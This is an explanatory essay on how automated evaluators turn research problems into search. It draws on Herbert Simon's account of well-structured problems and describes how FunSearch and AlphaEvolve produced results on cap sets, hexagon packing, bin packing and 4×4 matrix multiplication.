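# Automated evaluators and the conversion of open-ended research into search

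## What makes a research problem well structured?

An automated evaluator is a program that takes a proposed solution and returns a score, or a pass-or-fail verdict, without human help. Since 2023, several AI systems have made discoveries in mathematics and computer science by combining an evaluator with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write prose and code. The language model proposes solutions, often thousands of them, the evaluator scores them, and the system builds on the best. The best-known examples are FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind.

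All of this requires a problem that a program can score. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023), which introduced FunSearch, covers only problems that are easy to evaluate but hard to solve. Many research problems are not easy to evaluate. The usual terms for this difference, "well structured" and "ill structured", come from Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research. He set them out in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973).

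A program can score attempts to fit eleven regular hexagons with sides of length 1, without overlap, into the smallest possible regular hexagon. The independent geometer Maurizio Morandi found a packing in 2015 with an outer side of about 3.943, according to R&D World. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 3.9301 in 2025. *Hexagons in Hexagons*, an online list of such records, now gives 3.9245, for a packing that Timo Berthold and colleagues found in January 2026 and another group slightly improved a month later. The total improvement since 2015 is about half a percent, but nobody disputes it, because the packing with the shorter outer side is the better one.

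A laboratory with money for one new project must decide which question to study. A language model can rank the options, but someone still has to judge whether the ranking is good. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), which proposes ways of testing AI systems on each stage of research, leaves judgments of a question's importance and tractability to experts. It also warns that a system which starts a research programme around every unexplained anomaly is not good at finding problems. According to *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026), much of the difficulty of research lies in working out which problems are worth solving and how to frame them.

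### Generate and test

A candidate is a proposed solution that goes to an evaluator. It may be the desired object itself, such as a list of positions for eleven hexagons, but in recent systems it is usually a program that produces the object. The search space is the set of all candidates a system can propose. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaEvolve as having a generator, which is the language model, and an evaluator, which the user typically provides.

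The simplest way to combine the two is generate-and-test, which produces a candidate, tests it, keeps it if it beats the best so far, and repeats. Simon thought this procedure answered a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*, where Meno asks how anyone can look for a thing without already knowing what it is, and how the searcher would recognise it on finding it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the paradox to argue that discovery needs tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts Simon's 1976 reply that a problem is well posed when there is a test for any proposed solution and a generator that produces candidates. Simon's example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knew in 1976 whether it was true, but a program can check the even numbers one by one. A single failure would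 refute the conjecture, so a searcher can recognise a counterexample without already knowing one.

The reply does not provide a *good* generator. Suppose a program places the eleven hexagons at random, choosing two numbers for each hexagon's position and one for its angle. If each of the 33 numbers could take only a thousand values, there would be 10<sup>99</sup> layouts to try, and a computer that tested a billion layouts every second would need 10<sup>90</sup> seconds. A test and a generator are therefore enough to state a problem but far from enough to make it tractable, and Simon's 1973 account includes further requirements.

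### Simon's six conditions

Simon calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has some or all of six characteristics. In plain words:

1. There is a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution, and a machine can apply it.
2. At least one "problem space" can represent the starting point, the goal, and every other state that the solver might reach or consider.
3. A problem space can also represent the moves from one state to another, including illegal moves that the solver may want to think about.
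4. One or more such spaces can represent any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, the description of what each action does agrees completely with the laws of nature.
6. All of this holds in practice as well as in principle: the basic steps need only a practicable amount of computation, and the solver can get at the necessary information with a practicable amount of search.

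The hexagon problem can be tested mechanically. *DeltaEvolve* (2026), which presents a relative of AlphaEvolve, describes one such test. Eleven hexagons form 55 pairs, and for each pair the program looks for a straight line that separates the two. For shapes without dents, such a line exists exactly when they do not overlap. Eleven further checks test whether each hexagon lies inside the outer one. A layout that breaks a rule by more than a millionth of a unit scores zero. Any other layout's score is the outer hexagon's side length in an earlier record divided by its side length in the new layout (the full evaluator also takes computing time into account). A crude starting layout with an outer side of 8 scores about 0.49, and the present record scores slightly more than 1.

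The question, however, was how small the outer hexagon can be. This evaluator can check mechanically whether a packing is below 3.9245, but not whether it is the smallest possible. Comparing areas shows that the outer side must be at least the square root of 11, or about 3.317, and scoring a single layout cannot rule out a better packing between that bound and 3.9245. Work on such problems easily shifts from finding the smallest packing to finding a smaller one, which is usually harmless, but it means somebody has already prepared the problem slightly by replacing the question with a similar one that a program can score.

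States are easy to represent. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026), the source of the February improvement, describes each hexagon by its centre and angle of rotation, so a complete layout is a list of 33 numbers. A move changes some of these numbers, for example by sliding one hexagon to the left or turning another by two degrees. Packing programs also need the illegal moves that Simon insists on including. In one run that *DeltaEvolve* describes, the search got away from its crude starting grid by resolving overlaps step by step while it squeezed the outer boundary. The layouts along the way were not valid packings, so a problem space that contained only valid packings would have excluded that route.

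The demand about knowledge is the first that hexagon packing has trouble meeting. A list of 33 numbers can record a layout, but not the observation that good layouts come in more than one family. Kravatskiy and colleagues observed this when their system produced both the record packing, which resembles AlphaEvolve's, and a packing of side 3.9269 with a quite different structure. The list also cannot record their human expert's knowledge of numerical software. The expert obtained new records for 14, 17 and 23 hexagons by replacing one standard optimization routine with another and adjusting some settings. Simon raised the same doubt about proofs in formal logic. He concluded that if all the solver's resources must be specified in advance, a problem that is solved by looking at it in a new way is ill structured. By that standard, even hexagon packing is not fully well structured.

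A problem about eleven ideal hexagons doesn't involve the outside world, so nothing in its surroundings can behave unexpectedly. A factory that cuts hexagonal tiles from a sheet has to account for the width of the saw and the chance that the sheet will warp.

The last condition is practicable computation. A modern computer does 66 geometrical checks in far less than a second, and a full run of the search by Kravatskiy and colleagues took roughly ten hours on one machine. But this condition covers only the basic steps. Simon says explicitly that a problem can meet it and still need an impossible number of those steps to solve, so a well-structured problem can still be hard.

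The laboratory's choice of a question is far less well structured. There is no agreed criterion for judging the choice and no list of possible questions. Almost any fact could turn out to be relevant. The consequences of a choice depend on a part of nature that the laboratory wants to study because it does not yet understand it. The only direct test is to carry out the project, which may take years and still not show whether another project would have been better.

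### Why Simon gave no formal definition

Simon thought no definition could sort problems into well structured and ill structured. Phrases such as "practicable amounts of computation" have no meaning until one specifies the solver and how much computing power and time it has. The conditions therefore describe a relation between a problem and a solver, so the same problem can be well structured for one solver and ill structured for another.

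Simon used chess as an illustration. The rules determine what can follow from every move, so "the best move" is exactly defined in principle, but no program can trace all the consequences. Programs instead choose the move with the highest approximate score, and that move may still lose the game. Choosing a single move might count as a well-structured problem if one accepts the approximation, but playing a whole game does not, because each reply from the opponent changes the problem.

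Checkers shows that a problem can become better structured while its rules stay the same. Reed, who worked with Simon in the 1970s and reviewed these claims four decades later in *Educational Psychology Review*, recalls that the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer announced a checkers program in 2007 that would never lose. The proof had taken hundreds of computers nearly two decades because the board allows some 500 billion billion positions. Reed counts checkers as well structured anyway because its legal moves and goal are clearly specified. Simon's treatment of chess suggests a stricter standard, under which a test for perfect play does not satisfy the conditions if no existing machine can carry it out. By that standard, checkers gained some of its structure only as the computing was done. The stricter reading is more useful here because an evaluator must be able to finish running to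 judge a result.

Simon thought that well-structured and ill-structured problems differ in degree, but Goel (1992), in *Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, argued from recordings of people thinking aloud that they differ in substance. Three professional designers worked on tasks such as designing an automated post office for the Berkeley campus, while two students worked on a puzzle in which each letter of DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT stands for a digit. Explicit deductions made up 41% of the students' statements and 1.3% of the designers'. The designers also decided for themselves when a solution was good enough, and they tried to change the brief to suit what they already knew how to do.

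Goel's explanation of the contrast is useful, even though five people from opposite ends of a scale cannot show that the scale has a gap in the middle. Rules define a puzzle, so a person who lets the hexagons overlap in the final answer is no longer doing the packing problem. The constraints on a design are negotiable, and a designer who talks the client into something else is still designing. Research questions are also negotiable, so a laboratory can revise its question halfway through a project without breaking any rules.

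### Problems have to be prepared

Simon concluded that the world presents ill-structured problems, which become well structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver. He thought it no great exaggeration to say that all well-structured problems are made this way. The tile factory is an example. The factory's actual goal is to waste less material and money. To turn that goal into 33 numbers and a score, somebody must decide that the tiles are perfectly rigid, that the saw has no width, that the sheet is a hexagon, and that only the length of its side matters. Each decision makes the problem easier to score but a little less like the one the factory actually faces.

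The time needed to prepare a problem varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and needed at most a few hours, on average, to set one up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the same system, found that subject experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. The most likely reason for the difference is that mathematicians had already done most of the preparation. The 67 problems came from the literature, and most of them could be restated as bounds on a number.

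Simon argued, as he and Allen Newell had before, that search remains real intellectual work even after a problem has been prepared. If preparation were all the real work, only the first problem of any kind would be a problem, since the next could reuse the preparation. Hexagon packing supports his argument. Going from eleven hexagons to twelve requires changing only one number in the evaluator. Yet the best human packing of twelve had a side of 4.0000, and it took AlphaEvolve and its successors to reach 3.9416. When Kravatskiy and colleagues took the best program that a rival method had produced for eleven and ran it on twelve, the hexagons overlapped. Simon did concede that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

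An evaluator meets only one requirement of a well-structured problem, a mechanical test for solutions. Suppose a laboratory wants a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. The criterion is definite, and a robot with a meter can test any sample against it. But the meter does not provide a list of possible materials or of recipe changes worth trying, a way to represent what chemists know, or a theory that predicts what the furnace will produce. And if each sample takes a week to make, even the test is barely practical.

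In Simon's day people had to supply nearly all of this by hand. The General Problem Solver, which he developed with Newell and J. C. Shaw in the 1950s, needed a test for the solution, terms for describing states, operators with the conditions for using them, a list of differences between states, and a table showing which operators reduce which differences. AlphaEvolve's users have less to prepare and write no such table. They provide an evaluator, a description of the problem in ordinary language and a starting program, which may be quite naive. The programming language serves as the problem space, and the language model draws on its training to propose the moves.

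*How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) reports that Battleday and Gershman call solving well-defined problems the "easy" problem of AI for science and generating new ones the "hard" problem. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* asks who decides which problems get a test. Simon's list has five conditions besides a test, which raises the further questions of who or what supplies them, and for which problems anyone can.

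## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search with only a score to guide them?

The user of FunSearch or AlphaEvolve supplies an evaluator and a starting program, and the search then depends on scores. A score doesn't show why a candidate did badly or what to try next, so the system has to compare many candidates to find a direction. FunSearch's best-known result is on the cap set problem, which has a version small enough to work through by hand.

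### A cap set on nine points

The digits 0, 1 and 2 form nine pairs, from (0,0) to (2,2). To add two pairs, we add the digits in each place and keep the remainder after dividing by 3, so (1,2) + (1,2) = (2,1). A cap set is a collection of pairs in which no three different members add up to (0,0), and the problem is to find the largest one. On a three-by-three grid, three different pairs add up to (0,0) exactly when they lie on a line, if a line that runs off one edge may continue from the opposite edge.

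The evaluator checks every group of three pairs in the candidate and rejects the candidate if any group adds up to (0,0). If the candidate passes, its score is the number of pairs in it.

| Candidate | Check | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0), (0,1), (0,2) | The three add up to (0,0) | invalid |
| (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | The four groups of three add up to (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2) | 4 |
| The same four plus (2,2) | (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (0,0) | invalid |

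A cap set in this grid can have at most four members. If it had five, the rows would have to hold two, two and one, because no row can hold three. Besides its row, three lines pass through the member that is alone in its row, and together they cover all six points in the other two rows. The other four members lie on these three lines, so two of them must share a line, and together with the lone member they make three in a line.

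A computer could reach the same conclusion by scoring all 126 possible sets of five. That stops working when the lists of digits, or vectors, get longer. There are 6,561 vectors of eight digits, and the number of possible sets of them has nearly 2,000 digits. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only for vectors of up to six digits, or six dimensions. But checking a single candidate still takes little computation. Any two vectors determine the third that would complete a line with them, so a program can check a set of 512 vectors by looking up whether the set contains that third vector for each of its 130,816 pairs.

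### One function inside a fixed program

FunSearch improves a program that builds the set of vectors, instead of asking a language model to list all 512. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote most of the program and left the system to improve one short function, which takes a vector and returns its priority. The fixed part, which they call the skeleton, considers the vectors in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless it would complete a line with two vectors already there.

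The search can begin with a function that returns 0 for every vector, so that all the vectors tie. If the skeleton takes tied vectors in counting order, it picks (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2), picks (1,0) and (1,1), and skips the rest, which gives the set that scored 4 above. In higher dimensions the same function keeps exactly the vectors made of 0s and 1s, because any vector that contains a 2 completes a line with two earlier ones, the vector with its 2s changed to 0s and the vector with its 2s changed to 1s. In eight dimensions this makes 256 vectors. The record before FunSearch was 496, so a new function had to nearly double the naive score to match it.

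One round of the search goes as follows:

1. A database picks two earlier versions of the function, with a preference for high scores and short code.
2. It writes both into a prompt, the worse one first, under the names "priority_v0" and "priority_v1". Below them it adds the opening line of an empty function called "priority_v2".
3. The language model fills in the empty function. Two versions in rising order of quality give it a pattern to continue.
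4. An evaluator puts the new function into the skeleton, runs the program and scores the resulting set.
5. The database stores the function with its score, unless the program crashed, ran too long or produced an invalid set.

A loop like this can easily get stuck. If it always built on the highest-scoring programs, the database would soon fill with slight variations on one idea, which might not lead to better programs. FunSearch therefore divides its programs into separate populations, called islands, and draws on only one island for each prompt. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each emptied island with a copy of the best program from a surviving one.

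Within an island, the database groups programs that have identical scores on every test input. It chooses a group with probability proportional to e<sup>s/T</sup>, where s is the group's score and T is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 4, for example, it chooses a group about 2.7 times as often as one that scores 4 points lower. A lower temperature makes the preference stronger. The database still chooses weaker groups sometimes, which is useful because a mediocre program may contain an idea that a better one lacks.

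FunSearch used Codey, a code-writing model from Google's PaLM 2 family, with no extra training on these problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one and drew about a million samples from it. A typical set-up had 15 copies of the model writing functions and 150 processors scoring them.

### What FunSearch found

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions in only four of 140 runs. One valid set is enough to establish the result, but anyone who had tried the method once would probably have concluded that it did not work.

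The winning function was short enough to read. It gave a vector a different priority depending on whether the same digit appeared in mirrored positions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used this pattern to construct the set explicitly, without the search program.

Reading the code helped even more with the related question of how fast the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. Joining every vector of one cap set to every vector of another gives a larger cap set, so a set of size c in n dimensions guarantees growth by a factor of at least c<sup>1/n</sup> per dimension. For 512 vectors in eight dimensions, the factor is about 2.181. Mathematicians had already reached 2.2180 with "admissible sets", which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the bound to 2.2184. Its code treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three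 that looked interchangeable, and the researchers confirmed that the set had this kind of symmetry. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, a much smaller space, and reached 2.2202. The best upper bound is 2.756, so most of the gap remains. Every run on admissible sets beat the earlier bound, compared with four of 140 runs for the direct search.

FunSearch also worked on bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must put each into a bin before it sees the next. A standard rule, best fit, chooses the bin with the least free space that can still hold the item. Suppose an item of size 30 arrives when one bin has 35 units free and another has 70. Best fit uses the first bin and leaves a gap of 5 that may never be filled. The rules that FunSearch found tend to use the tightest bin only when the fit is nearly perfect, so they would be more likely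 to put this item in the second bin.

On four standard collections of problems, best fit used between 4.9% and 6.1% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used between 2.5% and 5.3% more. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more and FunSearch's rule 0.03% more. A good average on sample problems shows only that the rule works well on similar problems, whereas a valid cap set of 512 vectors proves that a set of that size exists. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore tested the rule on problems that had not been used to evolve it, including much longer ones, where its advantage grew.

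### From one function to whole programs

AlphaEvolve applies the same idea to larger pieces of code. In the version described in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the user marks the parts of a program that the system may change, and the rest serves as the skeleton. The system then samples a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. The language model replies with an edit to the parent. The system applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the new program and stores the program with its results.

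AlphaEvolve's prompt contains much more than the two functions in FunSearch's. It can include scores, the output of earlier programs, user instructions and whole research papers. The model usually answers with a list of replacements, each quoting the lines to remove and giving the new ones. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the program trains an image classifier. The model suggests that the network is too small, replaces its three blocks of layers with six, and switches to a different training routine to keep the larger network from fitting the training images too closely. The evaluator then trains the new network and measures how well it does, so nobody has to accept the model's reasoning.

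| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | One function, up to 10–20 lines of Python | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands can be enough |
| Time to score one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Language model | Small; a larger one brought no benefit | Stronger models give better results |
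| Scores | One | Several at once |

The more candidates a search needs, the less time it can spend scoring each one. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. At that rate, a thousand processors would need more than 11 years to score a million candidates, but only about four days to score a thousand. A model that makes better suggestions needs fewer candidates, so the method can handle problems where each candidate takes longer to score. Thousands of candidates are not always enough, however. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes runs that last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

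Users can save computing time with an evaluation cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests in which only candidates that do well on one test move on to the next. Suppose a quick test takes one minute and the full test takes ten hours. Giving 1,000 candidates the full test would take 10,000 hours. If all of them take the quick test first and only 50 pass, the total falls to about 517 hours. However, the quick test may discard a program that would have done well only on the hard cases.

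AlphaEvolve can also pursue several scores at once. This helps users who want a program that is both fast and accurate, but Novikov and colleagues found that extra scores often improved results even when the user cared about only one. They suspect that programs that do well on different measures are built differently, so a prompt containing several of them gives the model more varied material. The database is also designed to preserve variety. It combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that keeps the best program of each type instead of only the best overall.

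Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve's evolutionary search adds anything to what a good language model would do alone. For comparison, they gave the model the same starting program every time, so it could not build on its earlier successes. They ran both versions on fast matrix multiplication and on the problem of how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping. For the same amount of computing, the version without evolution did clearly worse on both, averaged over three runs.

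### Why look for programs instead of objects?

Even when the goal is a mathematical object such as a cap set, FunSearch searches for a program that generates it. This helps because the best objects are often regular, and a short program can describe a very large regular object. The largest admissible set that FunSearch found has 237,984 vectors, but the program that generates it is only a few lines long.

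Georgiev and colleagues use networks of 50 points to explain the advantage of searching through programs. The aim is to draw as many connections as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four. The obvious method starts from a random network and adds or removes one connection at a time, keeping the changes that help. It tends to get stuck at an irregular network that no single change can improve, though far better ones exist. The best network, which Alan Hoffman and Robert Singleton discovered in 1960, is highly symmetric, and a short program can produce it. Most of the irregular networks where the obvious method gets stuck have no short description, so a search through short programs is less likely to reach them. Many different programs also produce the same network, and the search needs to find only one of them.

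Older forms of evolutionary programming also searched through code, but people had to specify how a program could change. A random change to a line of code usually breaks it. A language model is trained on a lot of working code, so its changes usually produce a program that runs, and they may use standard techniques that apply to the problem.

The drawback is that language models are slow. In the time a language model takes to write one program, a computer can try an enormous number of changes to a network directly. Brute force is therefore hard to outperform when the score is quick to compute.

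### Search mode and generalizer mode

Calls to the language model are slow, so Georgiev and colleagues evolve programs that do the brute-force search themselves. In this *search mode*, each candidate is a program that receives the best object found so far and has a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve it. The candidate's score is the score of the best object it finds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of fast trials.

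The programs tend to specialize as the run goes on. Early ones make large changes to poor objects, and later ones make fine adjustments to good ones. A program from the end of a run might do badly if it started from scratch. The sequence of programs can be difficult to understand, but this hardly matters if the user only wants the object, since the evaluator's check doesn't depend on how the search found it.

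In one test of search mode, AlphaEvolve looked for a probability distribution on an interval of length one half. The goal was to make the sum of two independent draws from it have a distribution with the lowest possible peak. A uniform distribution gives a peak of height 2. Mathematicians had lowered this to about 1.510, and AlphaEvolve reached 1.5053 in its first round of results. Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheapest way to beat the old record was to run an inexpensive language model many times, for a total of a few dollars. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, but each token of output cost about a thirtieth as much. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

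Search mode finds one object for one size. A packing of eleven hexagons, for example, does not show how to pack twelve. In *generalizer mode*, the candidate is a program that must produce an object for any size, and its score is an average over many sizes. Researchers hope that a rule that works for all the tested sizes will work for the rest.

The nine-point grid can also illustrate this mode. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. The grid has four directions, which are horizontal, vertical and two diagonals. Its smallest Kakeya set has seven points, for example every point except (1,2) and (2,1). The general problem replaces the side length of 3 with a larger prime p and allows more dimensions.

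Georgiev and colleagues scored each program on many large primes p. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, which works for every p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this is 53 points out of 125. The first two terms match the best construction in the literature, so AlphaEvolve improved only the small remaining part. Because the formula covers infinitely many primes, scoring could not establish it, and other AI systems supplied the proof. In four and five dimensions, the researchers had to check the proofs by hand.

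A construction can be useful without being the best. For a related problem about Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional construction that was too complicated to analyse easily. The researchers simplified it and added ideas from probability, and the result was better than both AlphaEvolve's construction and those in the earlier literature.

A finite search can also produce a general result by finding a better structure to plug into an existing general argument. In *AI as a research partner*, Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan (2025) used AlphaEvolve to find finite structures that strengthen theorems about how hard it is to solve certain optimization problems even approximately.

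### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result of 2025 concerns matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2×2 matrices with eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen managed it with seven. One of the four entries in the answer, for instance, should be a<sub>11</sub>b<sub>12</sub> + a<sub>12</sub>b<sub>22</sub>. Strassen's method gets it by adding two products:

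(a<sub>11</sub> + a<sub>12</sub>)b<sub>22</sub> + a<sub>11</sub>(b<sub>12</sub> − b<sub>22</sub>)

The two a<sub>11</sub>b<sub>22</sub> terms cancel. This entry still takes two multiplications, but both products are reused in other entries of the answer, which reduces the total from eight multiplications to seven.

A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Applying Strassen's method first to the blocks and then to each block multiplication takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 using the standard method. Larger matrices can be split into blocks repeatedly. At each level, multiplying two blocks takes far more arithmetic than adding them, so the number of multiplications matters much more than the number of additions.

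Novikov and colleagues used a standard translation to turn this into a problem with a score. It represents matrix multiplication as a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with a place for every combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry in the answer. For 4×4 matrices, the table has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 places. A place holds 1 if the product of the first two entries contributes to the third, which happens in 64 places, and 0 otherwise. A multiplication method of Strassen's type writes this table as a sum of simple terms, with one term for each multiplication. The smallest possible number of terms is the tensor's rank. If 48 terms add up to exactly the right number in all 4,096 places, they give a correct method with 48 multiplications, and no further proof is needed.

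Starting from a standard routine, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that looked for these terms by numerical optimization. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points, rounded the resulting numbers to the nearest whole or half, and checked the sum. The score recorded the smallest number of terms the program reached and how often it reached that number. The frequency is useful because the smallest number rarely changes. A program that gets to 49 terms in three attempts out of ten is probably more promising than one that gets there once. Over 15 edits, AlphaEvolve added random noise to help the routine out of dead ends and a penalty that gradually pushed its numbers towards whole and half values.

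The resulting method uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 1,024 rows, it needs about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The study also covered matrices of other shapes. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics (2026)*, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 sizes and improved on it for 14, which leaves two where it fell short.

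The claim to a first needs some qualification. Another AI system had already found a method with 47 multiplications, though it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, also point to an earlier announcement of a result similar to AlphaEvolve's. They removed the complex numbers from AlphaEvolve's method by finding a transformation that changes its numbers but not how many terms it has. The resulting version uses only ordinary fractions. Later papers on making the method numerically accurate and fast include *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices (2026)* and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice (2026)*.

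### How often does AlphaEvolve succeed?

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way to arrange 593 balls, without overlap, so that they all touch a central ball of the same size, one more than the previous record.

The 20% is hard to interpret. Many of the matched constructions probably cannot be improved. But mathematicians suggested most of the problems behind the new records and advised on how to set them up, so the list is not a random sample of mathematics. Some of the improvements are also tiny. On a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

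In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues published a study of 67 problems that gives a fuller picture because it includes failures and problems they tried only briefly. AlphaEvolve again matched the literature in most cases and improved on it in several. In others it fell short of the known bound. The researchers think experts using conventional methods could have matched some of the improvements. They saw the scale as new, because a small team could work through dozens of problems without becoming specialists in each one.

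### Google's own computers

Some of the early results had direct commercial value. Google's data centres run jobs that each need a certain amount of processing power and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, those processors go to waste. Assigning jobs to machines is a form of bin packing with two limits per machine, and AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for assigning the jobs from the one Google was already using.

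The rule is short. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest priority, subject to some other considerations. A job that would take half of each has a priority of −3. One that would take 80% of the free processing power and 20% of the free memory has a priority of −5.25. The rule therefore avoids placements that use up one resource and strand the other.

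Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads, which may not have resembled the data centres closely enough. They therefore tested the winning rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across Google's machines and measured again. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, in line with the simulation. The engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because it was a few lines of readable code.

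AlphaEvolve also improved a routine that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The routine cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the hardware and the shape of the matrices. The new rule for choosing tiles made the routine 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. The engineers again kept half of the matrix shapes out of the search to test the result. In a third project, on the circuits of Google's AI chips, AlphaEvolve found some unnecessary bits to remove, but the software that Google uses later in the design process independently found the same saving.

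### Results from 2026

By 2026 people were using AlphaEvolve on many practical problems. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, reports that the system reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. On a problem about routing electricity through a grid, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also designed circuits for Google's Willow quantum processor with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. Its new results in mathematics include better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network can get before some pattern becomes unavoidable.

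Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July. The evaluator runs on the customer's own computers, and only the candidates and scores pass between the customer and Google. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) report in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* that the payments company Klarna doubled the speed at which it trains one of its models after trying nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. They also report that the retailer Coolblue improved its sales forecasts by more than 5% after 200 iterations. Google chose which successes to publish and did not report how many projects failed, so these examples are little evidence of a new customer's chances.

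One of these examples also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a system discovered a result or recalled it from training data. A laboratory at Old Dominion University used AlphaEvolve, with about 500 evaluations, to search for programs that model how death rates change with age. AlphaEvolve arrived at a formula that researchers had published in the 1990s. The laboratory describes this as a rediscovery with no prior knowledge of the literature, but Gemini's training data very likely included some of that literature. A new record on an open problem is better evidence of discovery, because the answer cannot have been in the training data.

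In pure mathematics and computer science, other AI methods have sometimes overtaken AlphaEvolve quickly. The number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices grows as a power of their size. In August, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, used the system to help lower the upper bound on that power from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Two months later the bound was down to 9/4, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an elementary proof of it.

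The general method has spread beyond Google. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Harvard and Anthropic, language models proposed circuits for quantum computers, and a separate evaluator checked and scored them. The score depended on the number of qubits, the quantum computer's units of memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive basic operation. On seven of eight tasks, the new circuits needed significantly fewer of both than the best earlier designs. On the eighth, the search found a new way to carry out a step in modular arithmetic, using a classical algorithm that had previously been impractical on quantum hardware.

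Scoring programs by running them also has limits in quantum computing. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum program only on small or specially restricted inputs, and no quantum computer is yet large enough to run the interesting cases. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) replaces the test run with a proof. Teams of AI agents write a quantum program along with a proof that it is correct and a calculation of the resources it needs, and the proof checker Lean verifies both. For one task in quantum arithmetic, the resulting program improved on the earlier baseline by a factor of 290, though no existing machine can run it at full size.

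## How much depends on the way people set up the problem?

Before AlphaEvolve scores its first candidate, people decide what a candidate can be, how to score it and what to tell the language model. Any record the search produces depends partly on those decisions. Georgiev and colleagues describe many of them in their study of 67 problems. In 2026 several other groups tried to measure the effect of such decisions by changing one part of a set-up and keeping the rest the same.

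### Making a problem searchable

One problem from the last section is to find a probability distribution on an interval of length one half so that the sum of two independent draws has the lowest possible peak. The distribution can have any shape, and describing an arbitrary shape exactly would take infinitely many numbers. People have to make such a problem finite before AlphaEvolve can work on it. They often do this by allowing only staircase-shaped distributions, which a list of step heights describes completely.

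The uniform distribution, with its peak of 2, is a single flat step. Suppose we use two steps instead, with two thirds of the probability in the left half of the interval and one third in the right half. The distribution of the sum then consists of straight segments, so its peak must be at one of three corners. Their heights are 16/9, 16/9 and 4/9, so the peak has fallen to about 1.78. More steps allow lower peaks. A particular curve with a peak of π/2, or about 1.571, was once conjectured to be the best possible, but computer searches over staircases had beaten it even before AlphaEvolve.

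Every staircase is a valid distribution, so restricting the search to staircases cannot produce a false record. The only risk is that the search misses a better distribution that needs more steps than the list allows.

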